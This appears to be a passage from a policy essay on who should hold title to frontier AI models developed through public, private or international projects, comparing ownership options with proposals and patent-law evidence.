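Supporters of contractor title argue that the best labs will join willingly only if they can keep and sell what they build. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and the leading AI companies, in which the companies can profit from frontier AI. Buying those companies would cost trillions of dollars, and seizing them would meet strong legal and political opposition. The companies' staff receive much of their pay in shares, so terms that removed the profit would deter engineers as well as investors.

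Private title also keeps the model, its code and the people who understand it in one organisation. The public benefits from the government's licence, from taxes and from whatever the company sells. Private title also means that the government does not gain sole control of a powerful technology. Belfield ranks a purely national project as more prone to misuse than a private one, because it would concentrate power that officials could use against democracy.

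Critics reply that a company cannot protect such a model. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a study by RAND, a research organisation, which found that without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing a model's weights. The paper suggests that this could lead the US government to seek more control. But a government can guard a model without owning it. In Belfield's plan, US security agencies would run the physical, computer and personnel security of the partnership's data centres.

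That addresses the worry about theft better than the worry about power. A company with title to a model trained at public expense could still sell it or decide who else may use it. The government would need a veto over both, and its own copy of the weights in case the company left.

### If the government owns it

The first argument for government title is that the public paid for the work. As owner, the government can also decide when to release the model, charge for its use and give it to a new contractor without asking the old one. Belfield ranks a national project as more secure than an allied or a private one because a state can impose strict vetting and security.

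Labs have the least reason to accept these terms. DuPont gave up its atomic patents for a one-dollar fee, but a frontier lab would be giving up its main product. The government could pay more, or train a model from scratch with its own staff, as Switzerland did with Apertus. If the lab left, the government would still own the weights, but the lab's replacement would not have its older code or experience.

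The more serious objection is that a government with exclusive control of a very capable model could use it for surveillance or to hold on to power. Supporters can answer that legislatures and courts have more control over an agency than over a company. But they can exercise that control only if they know what the agency is doing. As Belfield recounts, the Manhattan Project kept part of its money in an account hidden from Congress, the Cabinet and the vice president. A government-owned model would need overseers with security clearance and the power to stop its use, and the contract cannot create them.

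Strict security would also make recruitment harder. Staff might have to work in windowless rooms, report their finances and get approval to travel to conferences. But these restrictions come from the level of security, so a private owner that protected its weights equally well would need most of them too.

### If an international project owns it

Joint ownership gives countries a reason to contribute money, chips and researchers to a model they could not build alone, and makes it harder for one government to control the result. The fullest plan for joint ownership is in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which the research organisation Forethought presents as tentative work in progress. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can.

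An international body would own the project's models and hire one or more labs to develop them. If a lab left, the body would keep the weights and could hire another lab. The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other founding members 15%. Another 10% would go to all countries that agreed not to train rival models, and later members, including companies, could buy the remaining 23%. Shareholders would receive profits in proportion to their equity.

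More members mean more people who could leak or steal the weights. Klaus Fuchs, perhaps the most damaging spy in the Manhattan Project, was a British citizen. Forethought proposes encrypting the weights and dividing them among the founders, if this proves technically possible, so that unlocking them would require the consent of two-thirds of the founders. This protects stored weights better than weights in use, because the chips that run a model normally need to read the decrypted weights. Another reply, from a participant in an online discussion of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, is that countries that share in a joint project have less reason to build their own model and perhaps release it.

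Joint title does not guarantee joint control, however. Forethought's draft treaty allocates votes by equity but gives none to companies that buy equity. Releasing the weights or passing intellectual property to a company takes two-thirds of the votes. If companies bought the whole 23%, the United States would hold 52 of the 77 percentage points that carry votes, or 67.5%, and could make either decision alone. The main proposal prevents this by also requiring the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine countries listed, but the draft treaty omits that requirement.

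### If anyone can use it

Open release gives more people access than any other option. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and open weights let people without that money study them, test them for weaknesses and adapt them. No company or government can later withdraw the copies, so users can keep using the model if the developer closes or loses interest.

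A lab would give up the income from being the only supplier, so it would probably want the public to pay the full cost of training. It might accept less if it expected to sell hosting and support, or if the released model was well behind its best one.

Publishing the weights would also give them to criminals and hostile states. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) addresses this risk with a tiered approach, in which developers release more as they demonstrate that a model is safe. That is sensible, but a project meant to produce a frontier model cannot know in advance that its model will prove safe, so it needs an owner or guardian for the weights in the meantime.

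Releasing a model's weights also gives others less power than it appears to. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a developer who keeps the training data and computing power has given away a model but not the ability to make another. If a public project wants others to be able to build a successor, it also has to release its data and training code and give them access to chips.

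### What proposals for joint projects say about ownership

Most plans for a joint AI project describe its members, voting and security in much more detail than its property. Forethought's draft treaty is an exception. It gives the international body ownership of the intellectual property in its work, "including the resulting models". But the labs the body hires would do most of that work, and the draft has no terms for transferring their rights to the body or for the code and weights they bring with them. After *Stanford v. Roche*, a careful lawyer would want a signed assignment of rights from each lab.

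An earlier report, Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), recommends Intelsat as a model mainly for its weighted voting and how quickly governments set it up. The report accepts that countries may be less willing to share AI than satellite technology because AI has greater military uses. It leaves the sharing of benefits and the control of dangerous technology to future work, and does not propose who should own the models.

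Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, would go further and make one international facility the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. They want signatories to share the benefits fairly, but they do not say who would own the models, the inventions or the income. The consortium would begin by experimenting with models at about the level of GPT-4, which was one of OpenAI's best at the time. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis do not explain whether the consortium would train these models itself or get them from the labs, which would have just lost the right to build anything more advanced.

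Its terms for staff are more definite. Researchers would sign strict confidentiality agreements, with prison as a possible penalty, and could not join similar AI projects after they left. This would keep know-how inside the consortium more effectively than a licence could. Researchers would also have to give up much of their future careers, since the consortium would by design be the only lawful employer for the same work.

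Plans for a "CERN for AI" in Europe focus on access. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) suggests three stages. The institution would publish its early models. When models became too risky to publish, it would license the weights to qualified firms in return for funding. If licensing also became too dangerous, it would run the models itself and sell access. Private funders of particular programmes could get partial intellectual property rights. The institution would need some control over the weights, but the plan does not specify whether that control would come from ownership, a contract or possession of the only copy.

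Belfield also describes two ways to distribute a model without settling who owns it. The partnership could serve users in every member country from a central system, or send the weights to licensed companies and agencies, which would adapt the model and sell access in their own countries. Inspectors would check that the licensees did not copy the weights or train dangerous abilities into them. The paper's preferred comparison is the F-35 programme, which is a discouraging example for the allies because they paid for the jet but never got its source code.

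*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), by Martinet, Abecassis and colleagues, is for countries other than the United States and China. It comes closest to distinguishing background from foreground, since it would protect existing intellectual property and have members share what they develop together. It expressly includes industrial secrets as well as patents. The founders would decide whether to license the model, run it centrally or publish it. The blueprint suggests licensing rights could go to all members equally or depend on what each contributed.

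A lab would probably ask about the missing terms first. It can accept a treaty body's voting rules without much risk to its business, but it cannot sensibly hand over its best checkpoint without knowing who may copy it. If a government waits until after the treaty to negotiate these terms, it will have announced its plans, and perhaps its budget, before it knows what the lab will charge.

### What happened when ownership rules changed

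The clearest evidence that ownership affects effort comes from Norway. Until 2003, university researchers there owned their inventions and kept all the income, under what was called the "professor's privilege". A new law then gave universities two-thirds of the returns, according to PBS's *Did a Norwegian law inadvertently cut innovation in universities*.

Hvide and Jones (2018), in *University Innovation and the Professor's Privilege*, used data on Norwegian workers, firms and patents to measure the effect. After the change, university researchers started companies and obtained patents at about half the earlier rate, and the quality of both fell. Hvide and Jones think the most likely cause is that researchers lost a large share of their income rights.

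A public project should take this finding seriously, but the effect may differ in size. The Norwegian law moved rights from individuals to their employers, whereas engineers at AI labs normally assign their inventions to the company already. They also receive salaries and shares that professors do not. The study measured start-ups and patents, not the useful knowledge that researchers published or shared in other ways. It supports rewarding inventors adequately more strongly than it supports any particular choice of owner.

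Petra Moser and Alessandra Voena studied a US law from the First World War that let American firms license German-owned patents without the owners' consent. They found that American invention increased more in chemical fields where firms received these licences than in those where they did not.

Martin Watzinger and colleagues studied the 1956 antitrust settlement that required the Bell telephone company to license its existing patents for free. Other companies built more on Bell's inventions, but only outside telecommunications. Within that industry, Bell could still keep competitors out. A licence to a frontier model might likewise be of little use to a firm that cannot get enough chips to run it or enough customers.

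These results are consistent with the Norwegian one. The wartime law and the Bell settlement opened inventions that already existed, so they could not discourage anyone from making them, whereas the Norwegian law reduced the reward for future work. If a government opened one lab's existing model, other firms might quickly release many new products, but the lab and its competitors might become more reluctant to join the next public project.

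Supporters of the Bayh-Dole Act relied on licensing figures that Eisenberg criticised. These figures are weaker evidence because they do not show what would have happened to the same inventions under a different owner.

All this evidence is about patents, which are a poor guide to secret weights. A new licensee can read a published patent, but would need a copy of the weights to use the model. Researchers can also count patents and trace which later patents cite them, whereas labs rarely publish their most important methods. These studies generally treat more follow-on invention as a benefit, but a project whose model could help design a weapon would want to prevent some of it.

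### Combining the options

For a single government working with a private lab, the most promising way to divide the rights is probably to combine private title with public custody. The lab would own the model and could sell access to it, which would give it a reason to join. The government would guard the weights, keep a working copy and hold a permanent licence for public purposes, so it could continue the project if the lab left. Neither could publish the weights or move them elsewhere without the other's consent.

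The lab's main risk is that the government would use its copy for more than the licence allows, as the US Navy did with Bitmanagement's program. Logs that both sides can inspect would reduce this risk, as would dividing the encryption keys between the lab and the government. But if the government needs the lab's key to start the model, it no longer has an independent copy. The contract would have to specify when the lab must give up its key, which raises the same difficulties as escrow.

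When several governments share a project, it makes more sense for their joint body to own the new weights, since each government would distrust a model owned by another member's company. The lab could keep its background technology and receive a licence to sell the new model. This works best if the project trains the model from scratch. If it starts from the lab's base model, the joint body would also need a lasting licence to the base model.

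#### Dividing the uses or the time

A field-of-use licence lets different parties use the same technology for different purposes. The government might have the rights for defence and public services, and the lab for everything else. Such splits are common for drugs and materials, but they are poorly suited to a general-purpose model, because the same chatbot can draft letters for a minister or a bank, and the same physics model can be used by a weapons laboratory or a battery company. Dividing the rights by customer would be easier, with the lab serving private buyers and the government serving public bodies. The contract would still have to cover mixed cases, such as a private hospital treating publicly funded patients.

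The parties could also delay the lab's commercial rights until the model had passed safety tests or the government had used it to repair weaknesses in important computer systems. Under Forethought's draft, members would similarly vote on when to let a company commercialise the technology. A lab would find an open-ended delay hard to accept because models become outdated quickly. A fixed list of tests and a final date for the decision would make the risk easier to estimate.

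#### Paying the public back

A royalty gives the public a share of sales, and equity gives it a share of a whole company or project. Royalties are simpler, but a lab could avoid them by using what it learned to train a successor and selling that instead. Equity in the lab would cover the successor too. But it would give the government a financial interest in a company it regulates, which is a good reason for a separate fund to hold the shares.

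Equity can spread benefits beyond the countries that pay. Forethought's plan would divide half of the 10% reserved for countries in good standing equally among them and the other half by population. If the project made $10 billion in profit and 190 countries qualified, each would receive about $2.6 million from the equal half. A country with 1% of their combined population would receive another $5 million. These sums are small, but the plan is meant for the possibility that AI profits become enormous.

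Another approach is to let the public buy shares in the labs directly, as *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* proposes. One commenter objected that this would legitimise extra influence and very high returns for founders and early investors. A government that received shares in return for funding would reduce their portion but not remove their existing advantage. *Global Public Benefit AI Lab*, a campaign proposal, would instead have labs contribute their intellectual property to a joint venture of states, which would earn money by licensing it. The venture would have to offer the labs much more than a share of uncertain licence fees.

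#### Sharing safety work more widely

Members could publish methods for testing and monitoring models but restrict the weights and the methods for making models more capable to a small group. Other labs would then have less excuse for poor safety, and the project would not be helping them compete. A contract can do this by giving the government unlimited rights in safety tools and reports and narrower rights in training code.

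Some research belongs in both categories. One example is a safety method that gets the same ability from a smaller and more predictable model, but could also make the largest models much more powerful. Hausenloy and colleagues, who give this example, would therefore have experts check research before the consortium shared it, even with member countries. The project would need to choose those experts carefully, since a lab could call a useful safety method dangerous to keep it from competitors.

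#### Agreeing for a few years at a time

Governments may not be able to settle all of this until they know what the model can do. INTELSAT began in 1964 under interim agreements that gave the United States 60.1% of the votes, and the permanent agreements of 1973 capped its share at 40%. According to Forethought, the United States agreed to later talks in return for early control, and everyone expected its technical lead to shrink.

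An AI project could likewise settle the rights to its first model and renegotiate for later ones. But if the leading country were further ahead in AI by then, it would have little reason to give anything up. The first agreement should therefore state who keeps which copies and licences if later talks fail.
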